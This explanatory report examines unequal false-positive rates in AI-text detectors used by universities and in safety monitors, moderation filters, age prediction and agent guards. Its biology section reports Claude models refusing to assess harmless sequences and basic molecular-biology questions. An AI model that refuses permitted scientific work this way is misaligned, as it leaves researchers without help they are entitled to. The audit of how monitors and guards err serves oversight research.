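Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if some people write very much like an AI, any detector that judges a single text must either flag their writing often or miss most AI text. This limit doesn't depend on how many students use AI.

His proofs measure how alike two sources of text are by their total variation distance, where 0 means identical. A detector's flag rates on two sources can't differ by more than this distance. If a student's writing is within 0.05 of AI output, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must therefore flag at least 75% of that student's honest work. Garland draws three conclusions:

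- If a share π of students write within a distance δ of AI output, a detector with detection rate *D* has an average false positive rate of at least π · (*D* − δ). With 10% of students within 0.05 and a detection rate of 80%, that is 7.5%, or about 750 false flags among 10,000 honest students with one essay each.
- If a university wants no student to face a false positive rate above α, the detection rate can be at most α plus the distance between AI output and the student who writes most like it. With α at 1% and a distance of 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI text.
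- A group's average false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and AI output. At a distance of 0.5, for example, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 30% of the group's essays.

The proofs are sound, and Garland says that the mathematics is standard. The conclusions matter in practice only if the overlap is large, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured it. He chose the values in his first example to reproduce the false positive rates of 10% to 20% that some earlier studies reported.

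### Do some people write that much like an AI?

Garland considers an overlap of 5% to 20% of students plausible at diverse universities, partly because Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged 61% of 91 TOEFL essays. Overlap does force a detector to make false flags, but a poor detector can make them without any overlap, so this result doesn't prove that overlap exists. Pangram, another detector, flagged none of the same essays in a test by its makers.

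Garland's first bound also gives a better test. Rearranged, it caps the overlapping share of writers at the false positive rate divided by (*D* − δ). In the tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram caught at least 97% of AI passages and flagged none of 1,992 human ones. If a tenth of that human writing had been within 0.05 of the AI output, Pangram would have had to flag about 180 human passages. Allowing for chance, the results limit the overlapping share to about 0.2%.

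That figure covers novels, news, reviews and other published writing rather than coursework. For learners, Pangram's makers report that it falsely flagged five of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. If Pangram also catches at least 80% of AI essays on the same tasks, the share of overlapping writers is at most about 0.3%. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the company's own test.

Overlap may be much larger in other conditions. Garland expects more of it on restricted tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article, than on personal reflections. Short answers are another likely case. When Janga and Zhan set Binoculars to wrongly flag about 5% of human passages, it caught 59% of AI passages of 200 tokens but only 11% of those of 10 tokens. A better detector might catch more of the short passages, so this doesn't prove overlap either. Overlap also depends on how people use AI.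 A student who asks a model to imitate their earlier essays gets text more like their own writing.

The bound for individual students is harder to dismiss, because one unusual writer is enough for it to apply. Even an overlap of 0.2% would mean 20 students at a university of 10,000, and a detector that catches most AI text would flag most of their honest work. No university could check that every student's false positive rate is below 1%, because by the rule of three that would take about 300 honest essays from each student with no false flags. A university can realistically promise a maximum false positive rate for groups, but not for each person.

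### One threshold or several

Smirnov found no training method that reliably removed a detector's bias against formal writing without weakening detection. A university can't retrain a commercial detector anyway, but it can often choose the threshold.

Suppose human-written essays score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average for non-native writers than for native writers, while AI essays score the same in both groups. Assume also that scores follow bell curves of equal width. The university starts with a threshold that flags 1% of native writers' human-written essays and catches 80% of AI essays.

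| Policy | False positives, native | False positives, non-native | Detection, native | Detection, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1% | 2.1% | 80% | 80% |
| Separate thresholds | 1% | 1% | 80% | 71% |
| Stricter threshold for everyone | 0.4% | 1% | 71% | 71% |

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues generally for a single threshold. It recommends that institutions estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, because the groups contain different mixtures of clear and borderline cases. Equalizing the rates can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk.

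However, their single threshold applies to the probability that something is true, not to a detector's raw score, and that probability depends on the group's base rate. Suppose an essay gets a score that is 40 times as common among AI-written essays as among human-written ones. The probability that AI wrote it is 82% in a group where AI wrote 10% of the essays, and 94% in a group where AI wrote 30%. A 90% threshold would therefore flag the essay only if its author belonged to the second group. That may be reasonable for a bank predicting defaults, but a university would be treating a student as more suspect because of what other students did.

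A single threshold on the raw score requires no information about the writer, and nobody can get easier treatment by claiming to belong to a particular group. But it leaves any difference in false positive rates between groups in place.

### Thresholds by group

Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve equalized odds by giving each group its own threshold. If the detector separates human from AI text better in one group, separate thresholds may not equalize both error rates. The institution then has to make the detector perform worse for that group, for example by ignoring some of the detector's flags at random. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the institution is worse off with a poor classifier and so has a reason to improve it. But if a university only wants equal false positive rates, separate thresholds are enough, as in the table.

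The legal objection to separate thresholds is strongest in the United States. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that American courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as suspect and examine them closely. That scrutiny would affect public universities. In 1991, Congress banned a similar practice, adjusting job applicants' test scores by ethnic group. First language is a different category, but a court might see it as a substitute for national origin. Borsboom and colleagues note that people widely consider different pass marks for different groups unfair, if not illegal. Supporters could reply that a shared threshold already treats honest writers differently.

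A university must also know which group each student belongs to. It may have nationality and English test scores on record, but nationality is a poor guide to first language, and many autistic students never disclose their diagnosis. Researchers often lack this information too. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) reports that its student essays had no demographic labels, which ruled out a proper comparison of groups.

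Separate thresholds also give students a reason to misreport their language background. In the table, a student who relies on AI could reduce the risk of detection from 80% to 71% by registering as a non-native writer. Instructors who know that the threshold is more lenient for non-native writers might then become more suspicious of the honest ones.

### Thresholds by kind of text

Some researchers set thresholds by features of the text instead of the writer's identity. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) divided texts into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative tone, and the personality that another model inferred from the writing. Its method, FairOPT, gives each group its own threshold. Compared with a single threshold of 0.5, FairOPT reduced the gap between the highest and lowest false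 positive rates from 95 to 43 percentage points, while average accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 63.4%.

These results are less impressive than they look. A gap of 43 points is still very large, and an accuracy of 63% is poor when guessing would give 50%. The paper also reports accuracies of around 90% on each of its three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure. Most importantly, almost all of FairOPT's thresholds are between 0.94 and 1, much stricter than 0.5. Using one similarly strict threshold for every text might also have removed much of the gap, but Jung and colleagues compared FairOPT only with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.29.

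Other work gives better reasons to take the kind of text into account. *READER* (2026) found that most of the existing detectors it tested were less accurate with a single threshold than with a separate one for each subject area, although it chose both kinds of threshold on the test data. *MoSEs* (2025) calculates a threshold for each text from its style.

Thresholds set by kind of text can be applied without recording each student's first language, which probably removes most of the legal risk. But they help a group only if its false flags come from the text features used to set the thresholds. Jung and colleagues didn't measure error rates by first language, so their results don't show whether FairOPT would help non-native writers. These thresholds are also easier to game, because anyone can ask a model to rewrite an essay in whatever style has the most lenient threshold.

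### Guaranteed error rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction to put an upper limit on a detector's false positive rate. It works with any detector:

1. Collect *n* texts that people are known to have written, and score them.
2. Score the new text, and count how many of the *n* texts score at least as high.
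3. Add 1 to that count and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Flag the text only if the result is no greater than the chosen limit α.

With 999 human texts and a limit of 1%, the detector flags a new text only if at most nine of the 999 score at least as high. If a person wrote the new text under the same conditions as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten and getting flagged is 1%. This limit also covers future texts that resemble the collection, unlike the policy cap that Jabarian and Imas applied to their test passages.

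Zhu and colleagues repeat the calculation for each range of text lengths. A stricter limit still lowers the detection rate. With the detector Fast-DetectGPT on one benchmark, the rate fell from 80% at a limit of 20% to 59% at a limit of 0.5%. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) reports another conformal-style check, in which its detector's error rates stayed close to the chosen ones in eight categories of human writing.

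The guarantee is an average over possible collections of human texts. When Janga and Zhan drew 300 collections and set a limit of 5%, the average false positive rate was about 5% at every length, but the rate for a single collection typically ranged from about 3% to 7%. Their system can also refuse to judge texts of a given length if the detector catches too few AI texts at that length. When they required a detection rate of 80%, it refused all texts of up to 200 tokens. Refusing doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the decision to refuse depends on the text's length and not on its score.

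A limit on the overall error rate doesn't limit the rate for each group. Janga and Zhan conclude from their detector's high error rate on Wikipedia passages that non-native writers need their own calibration. If a university runs the procedure separately for each group and judges students only against their own group, it is using group thresholds again, which raises the same objections.

The university could instead flag an essay only if its score exceeds the limit's threshold for every group. This applies the stricter threshold to everyone, as in the table. It keeps the false-positive rate for each tested group below the limit. The university doesn't have to ask which group a student belongs to, and students gain nothing by claiming to belong to another. However, the detection rate is lower for everyone. The university also needs enough human essays from each group. With fewer than 99 from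 any group, the procedure could never flag anything at a limit of 1%.

No threshold rule protects a group that the university hasn't tested. The guarantee also weakens if the university relies on essays from before ChatGPT and students' writing has since changed. Supervised essays can be more recent, but students write them under different conditions from coursework.

### When a flag leads to punishment

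Equal false positive rates matter most if a flag leads to punishment. Chouldechova shows why with a simple policy that gives everyone either a light or a heavy penalty, depending on their score. Among people who did nothing wrong, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the heavy and light penalties. If a flagged student loses ten marks, the detector with rates of 1.0% and 3.8% leads to an average loss of 0.1 marks for honest students in the low-use group and 0.38 for those in the high-use group. About one honest student in 26 in the high-use group loses all ten marks, and the rest lose none.

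Equal precision is a serious alternative to equal false positive rates. When false positive rates are equal, 10% of flags in the low-use group are wrong, compared with 3% in the high-use group. A student accused in the low-use group could fairly object that the university is punishing people in that group on weaker evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument also has some force, because making error rates equal can require the university to ignore good evidence against some students.

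But equalizing precision would expose honest students in the high-use group to more false flags because others in their group used AI. A university can deal with low precision more fairly by requiring further evidence before it punishes anyone. It can also measure false positive rates on essays it knows humans wrote, whereas measuring precision on real coursework requires knowing who cheated. The best rule for punishment is therefore to keep the false positive rate below a low limit in every group and require a minimum standard of evidence in each case. Unequal detection rates are a lesser wrong, but they still matter because honest students lose out if classmates can use AI undetected.

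### When a flag only leads to a second look

If a flag only prompts someone to read an essay more closely, precision and detection become more important. A reviewer who finds that most flags on one group are wrong may start to dismiss them all, while one who doesn't know this may trust them too much. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue for calibration on the grounds that if the same score means different things in different groups, decision-makers have a reason to treat those groups differently.

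Some flags help the person flagged. Chouldechova gives the example of a risk score used to direct support to people after a conviction. If a university used a detector to offer writing support, the main unfairness would be missing more of the students who needed it in one group than in another, so equal detection rates would matter most.

The argument for giving false positives less weight depends on what the review after a flag involves. If an instructor spends ten minutes on an essay and the student never hears about it, a false flag does little harm. But if the university withholds the student's results for months, as Australian Catholic University did in one case, the limit on the false positive rate should be the same as for a punishment.

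Careful review also reduces the harm without making it equal. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1.0% in the low-use group and 3.8% in the high-use group, and reviewers clear 95% of false flags in both. Then about 0.5 and 1.9 honest students per thousand, respectively, are wrongly found to have cheated. The high-use group still has nearly four times the risk, and 38 of its honest students per thousand go through a review, compared with 10 in the low-use group.

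## Do the classifiers that watch AI systems and their users make unequal errors too?

Safety monitors make unequal errors too. Filters for hateful text flag harmless posts more often when the posts are in African American English or are about some minorities. Many monitors for AI agents change some of their verdicts when the user writes in another language, even if the agent does the same thing. One set of filters from the AI company Anthropic wrongly flagged expert-level chemistry questions 17 times as often as easier ones. But AI companies seem to have published few error rates for the filters around their chatbots, and hardly any broken down by user group.

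### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Researchers first documented the problem in toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find insults, threats and hate speech. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate or abuse. The classifiers trained on each collection tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Sap and colleagues reported a similar bias the same year and, according to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), found that it suppresses speech by Black authors more often than speech by others.

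Test designers would call a higher flag rate alone "impact", because the tweets might really differ in how abusive they are. The human labels, however, suggest that much of the gap was error. In one collection, people had labelled 98% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 80% of those in standard English, according to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021). A classifier trained on such labels can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

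Biased labels also make the errors hard to measure, because the toxicity of a tweet is always someone's judgment, unlike the authorship of an old essay. Only about 100 of that collection's 4,878 tweets in African American English are labelled harmless, and a false positive rate for the dialect would be based on those 100 alone. If the classifier copied the labellers' mistakes, an audit using the same labels would count those flags as correct.

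The tweets' dialect labels are also uncertain, because researchers often estimated them with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this model may rely on the same negative word associations as the toxicity classifiers.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had some success with adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from using signs of dialect. The training substantially reduced the false positive rate for African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech. Smirnov did not have similar success with AI-content detectors.

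Dialect still affects newer scoring models, including the reward models that developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. These models influence how a chatbot learns to write, though they don't block anyone.

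### Commercial moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows their results for Civil Comments, a collection of long comments with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts that often express hate through stereotypes and insinuation.

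| Service | Civil Comments, harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments, hateful texts missed | SBIC, harmless texts flagged | SBIC, hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

On a third collection, of short explicit posts, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless texts. About half the texts in each collection were hateful, so the services' precision was higher than it would be where hateful texts are rarer. If only 2% of the comments on a website were hateful, about one in five of Amazon's flags would be correct, even at its error rates on Civil Comments.

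Hartmann and colleagues also compared groups, based on whom a text is about rather than who wrote it. Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless sentences in a collection called ToxiGen. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half hateful and half harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and meant to be difficult, so the rate of false flags on ordinary posts could be much lower.

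The harmless sentences about one group could also be more borderline than those about another. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the word for the group. They conclude from this and other tests that the services often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too many replies that argued against hate. They also missed many insinuations, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so the same group can be subject to both kinds of error.

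Filters designed for chatbots have a similar problem. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI. Across the five, text related to identity was more likely than other text to be wrongly suppressed. The reasons given for flagging followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag content about disability as related to self-harm or health, and content about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful. An audit that combines all the categories would miss this difference, even though a self-harm flag and a hate flag may lead to different treatment.

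The choice of service also matters. Fasching and Lelkes's *Model-Dependent Moderation* compared seven systems, including chatbots used as moderators, and found that they often judged the same content differently. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the systems agreed more on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about people's education, interests or class. One explanation is that developers test their systems mainly on the first three. When two systems disagree about a sentence with a clear answer, at least one must be wrong, but the amount of disagreement doesn't show how often each system errs.

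### Words that depend on the speaker

Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how filters treat such language on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. The filters included OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI.

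WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so its flags did almost nothing to distinguish the two. The test was somewhat unfair to WildGuard, which is designed to check chatbot requests, not standalone posts, but the other systems also did badly. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No system scored above 0.30 for the three slurs combined. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly all scored below zero and the best reached 0.04.

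With only 100 posts per slur, a flag rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between systems could be due to chance. The annotators also judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group in question, but a filter that sees only the text lacks that information. Supplying it would require a record of users' race or sexuality, which raises the same objections as separate thresholds for groups.

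ShieldGemma takes its policy as ordinary text, so users can change the policy without retraining the model. They can't do this with Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This removed some false flags, but Chance and Chang think it worked mostly like a higher threshold and would also let more real abuse through.

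### Filters in several languages

*Exstill* (2026) compares its developer's filters with four public ones on 72,229 test items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless content, the lowest rate. The developer's larger filter flagged 9.8%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

Llama Guard 4's low rate came with many missed harmful prompts, especially outside English. On prompts in the other five languages, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 56%, while the other filters scored between 83% and 88%. If nine in ten of its flags were right, it caught only about 41% of the harmful prompts. The other filters did well on the same prompts, so the prompts' difficulty can't explain the low score. The developer has an interest in the comparison, but the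 larger Qwen3Guard narrowly beat the developer's own filter on these prompts.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 4% in French, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. These low rates aren't surprising, because ShieldGemma's developers built it to detect other harms, such as hate speech and harassment. The differences between them mean less here because the model would give users almost no protection from misinformation in any of these languages.

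### Expert questions in chemistry and biology

Anthropic has published one of the clearest breakdowns of a safety monitor's errors, though it groups questions by difficulty, not by who asks them. The company's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping with dangerous projects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says they did this without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, an expert-level one.

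An overall rate can hide such a gap. Suppose one chemistry question in a hundred is like GPQA's and the rest are like MMLU's. The overall false positive rate is then 1.7%, but the hard questions receive 15% of the false flags. People who ask the hard questions are much more likely to be professional chemists than people who ask the easier ones. If errors are independent, someone who asks ten hard questions has a 95% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 14% for someone who asks ten easier ones.

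Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness to attack. Anthropic concludes that the high rate is mostly due to the limited ability of smaller classifiers and should fall as models improve. The figures date from January 2025, so Anthropic's current filters may do better or worse.

The chatbot itself can also refuse a biologist's request. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models screened biological sequences for hazards, a task that helps prevent misuse, and sometimes refused to assess a sequence at all.

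| Model | Refused to assess harmless sequences | Refused to assess toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences nearly six times as often as Opus 4.8. It also refused toxins more often, but that difference could be due to chance, so Sonnet 5 may not have been any more cautious about toxins. These rates measure refusals by the models themselves, not by a separate filter, but a refusal from either leaves the person doing the screening without an answer.

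Working scientists have complained about such refusals without giving rates. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher writes that Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Later, Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method for analyzing clinical samples, although the earlier Opus 5 answered it. Anthropic acknowledged in a notice to users that the newer model's safeguards "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work". One person's account can't show how common these refusals are, but it suggests that biologists may not be able to predict which questions a filter will block.

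The company running a classifier often can't tell which flags are mistakes. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked accounts over biological research. The users had got around its regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic said they were working scientists and admitted that it couldn't be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate research. It had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. If nobody can determine whether such flags are correct, nobody can calculate the classifier's precision or compare it between countries or types of institution.

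Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published false positive rates for their biology and cybersecurity filters broken down by the user's profession, country or first language. There seems to be no public figure even for how often the filters block legitimate security researchers overall.

### Adults judged to be children

Some monitors estimate the user's age. ChatGPT began to do this in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists signals the system uses, such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. If the system predicts that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to a version for teenagers, which restricts sensitive content and some features.

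OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect", but it doesn't seem to have published how often the system misjudges adults, either overall or by group. The available evidence consists of complaints, such as those in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OECD's *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, describes the same problem. Adults who share interests or habits with teenagers are presumably misjudged more often, but complaints can't show whether this is true.

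The system made the opposite error with about 12% of minors, classifying them as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI could reduce this number by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults.

An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If software estimates the person's age from the selfie, this check may also make unequal errors. NIST, the American standards agency, tested such software on about 11.5 million photos in 2024. Error rates were higher for female faces and differed by region of birth, according to ID Tech Wire's *No Clear Winner in NIST Age Estimation Assessment*. Biometric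 Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in a later update to the tests, average errors and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest algorithms. Persona's software may perform differently from the algorithms NIST tested.

The threshold also determines which adults have to prove their age some other way. A website that wants to keep out minors can admit only people whose estimated age is at least 25. With this rule, the best algorithm in NIST's later update wrongly admitted about 1.7% of those who were too young. But even a 20-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly would need other proof. NIST defines its error rates separately for people of each age, so its results can show how much this affects young adults. OpenAI's public documents don't include comparable results.

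### Groups when the monitor watches an agent

When a monitor wrongly stops an AI agent, the error harms the person who asked for the work. An auditor can still compare error rates across groups of people, but the monitor may receive only a request and a series of actions. In that case, the auditor can compare error rates only by the language of the request, the type of task and the model doing the work.

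In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, which are monitors that check each action before an agent takes it. The test contained 868 safe and 352 dangerous actions in settings such as banking, travel and office work. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers translated only the user's request and left the agent's actions and the correct verdicts unchanged. They could therefore compare languages on identical actions, which is a closer match than most audits of AI-content detectors achieve.

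The table shows each guard's rates in English and how many percentage points they changed in two other languages.

| Guard | Safe actions blocked, English | Change in German | Change in Amharic | Dangerous actions caught, English | Change in German | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 97.7% | 0 | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.8 | 89.2% | −2.6 | +0.3 |
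| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +5.0 | 97.7% | 0 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.1 | −7.4 |

Medium-sized open models tended to block more safe actions in languages other than English, while some small ones caught fewer dangerous actions. The effect was usually larger for languages with less written material online. Some verdicts change by chance, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the share that changed when they altered only the spacing in the English request. Among nine guard models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed an extra 1.5% of verdicts for French and 4.4% for Amharic. Rewording the request in English had a smaller effect.

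English speakers didn't always face the fewest errors. ShieldAgent, a guard built to watch agents, blocked 44% of safe actions when the request was in English, and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in the other languages. It caught dangerous actions about as often in those languages as in English.

Most of these gaps are small compared with the differences between guards. Nemotron 3.5 blocked about 39% of safe actions for requests in Amharic and 34% for those in English. Replacing it with Gemini 3.8 Flash would help Amharic speakers far more than closing that gap of 5 percentage points. However, all the general-purpose models used the same instructions, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that these gave the open models high false positive rates.

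Gemini treated the languages equally because it did not use the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request, Gemini's verdicts on the original test did not change. The record of the agent's earlier steps evidently contained enough information for those verdicts. In other settings, the request may be the only sign that an unusual action is permitted, and a guard that does not use it would then make mistakes in every language.

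Errors also clustered in particular tasks. When a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris was translated into Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of that task's 26 actions, up from 12%. If the additional blocked actions, about 21 in total, were all safe, this one request could account for 2.4 of the 2.8 percentage points by which TS-Guard's false positive rate rose in Turkish. Long lists of numbered tasks caused similar jumps in several guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their margins of error are probably too narrow because there were only 58 different requests. Some of the measured gaps between languages may come from a few tasks rather than from a general difference between the languages.

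*VerifierBench* (2026) found that errors clustered even more strongly in a related kind of software, programs that AI models had written to check whether an agent had completed a task correctly. These programs aren't safety monitors, but they can also reject good work. In one set of runs, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything they checked, and these produced at least 93% of all false rejections. Correct work could never pass on those tasks, while false rejections were rare on the rest, so an average false positive rate would not describe either group.

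The type of task can also indicate who the user is. A monitor that often blocks harmless work on toxins or software vulnerabilities will mostly affect biologists and security researchers, even if it has no data about who its users are. The tests of agent guards covered everyday office work and travel planning, so they don't show how often a guard would block these professionals.

Nobody seems to have published a monitor's false positive rates broken down by the model it monitors. These rates could plausibly differ, because models explain their plans and use tools differently, and a monitor developed on one model's behavior might misclassify another's. An auditor could test this by giving several models the same harmless tasks and comparing how often the monitor stops each model.

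## What measurement rules should a safety monitor meet?

Before relying on a safety monitor, its operator should know how often it flags harmless requests and misses dangerous ones in each group of people it affects. The operator should also limit what a flag can lead to. The practices of test designers translate into eight rules:

1. State what the score measures and which actions it may support.
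2. Name the groups to check before seeing any results.
3. Measure false positives and misses in each group, at the threshold in use, on items whose true status the auditor knows.
4. Report the gap between groups both before and after matching.
5. Test enough items to detect a gap that matters.
6. Decide in advance how large a gap triggers a review.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the monitor, the threshold or the population changes.
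8. Require independent evidence and offer an appeal before any penalty.

### What the score is for

A safety monitor's score can be good enough to justify one action but too weak for another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open multilingual safety monitor, lists actions a system might take after checking a request: allow it, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. The operator should write down the standard a score must meet before the system takes each action.

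Evidence that a request asks how to make a toxin may justify withholding the answer. Banning the user or reporting them to the police also requires evidence that they mean to do harm. A toxicologist and a poisoner could send the same request, so a monitor that checks only the request can't provide that evidence.

Operators don't need to list every danger in advance. A monitor can have a broad category for unforeseen threats, as long as a flag in that category leads only to a mild action, such as a closer look by a person.

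### Which groups to check

An auditor who tests many groups will probably find some gaps by chance, and one who chooses which groups to compare after seeing the results can pick whichever gap is largest.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, show how to limit this problem. They tested four training-data filters and three guard models (monitors for chatbots) on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They analyzed only regions with at least 50 sentences and adjusted their results with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a study reports.

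For a safety monitor, the list should include groups defined by language, profession and task, because these affect what people ask and how they word it. *Poly-Guard* (2025), for example, reports guard models' false positive rates on legal content separately. If the monitor oversees AI agents, the list should also include the models being monitored.

A fixed list of groups to test can leave out one that nobody thought of. The best-known early audit of AI-content detectors compared non-native English writers with American schoolchildren and did not cover autistic writers. Operators can use complaints and appeals to find missing groups. They should then test any suspected gap in error rates on new data, because the complaints that suggested it can't also confirm it.

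### Both kinds of error, on items with a known answer

A monitor that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so an audit needs to count misses too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open language models for both kinds of error. The models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups and consistently failed to block attacks aimed at disabled people. An audit that counted only refusals of harmless prompts would have missed the failure to protect disabled people.

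The auditor should measure error rates at the threshold the operator uses. If the operator logs requests at one threshold and blocks them at a higher one, the audit should report error rates at both.

It is harder to find items with a known answer for a monitor than for an AI-content detector, because no date proves that a request was harmless. There are three practical sources:

- **Harmless items.** Professionals can supply questions from their own work, and auditors can add questions from textbooks and exams.
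- **Dangerous items.** Specialists can write requests that would give real help to an attacker.
- **Borderline items.** Several people can judge these independently, and the audit can report how often they disagree.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the measured false positive rate. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 90% of dangerous ones. If 1% of the requests labelled harmless are actually dangerous, the measured false positive rate will be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 1.9%. If only one group's labels contain these mistakes, the measured rates will differ between groups even though the true rates are the same.

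Some requests have no agreed answer. Two students who labelled 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed 85% of the time on whether to remove a sentence. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* finds that estimates of harmful compliance depend heavily on who judges the borderline cases, and recommends using several different evaluators. An auditor can also publish error rates with and without the borderline cases. If a gap between groups appears only when those cases are included, it may come from the labels.

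### Raw gaps and matched gaps

The raw gap is the difference between two groups' error rates. It shows how much more often the monitor flags harmless requests from one group than from the other. The matched gap is the same difference measured on requests that are alike in subject and difficulty, so it helps show whether the monitor is reacting to something else, such as the language.

Matching should carry more weight for a safety monitor than for a detector, because some harmless requests are closer to dangerous ones than others. A question about how a virus enters a cell, for example, has more in common with a dangerous request than a question about baking bread does. A monitor may therefore have to falsely flag virologists somewhat more often to catch real attacks. A detector has no similar justification for falsely flagging learners' essays more often, since their essays are as human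 as anyone else's.

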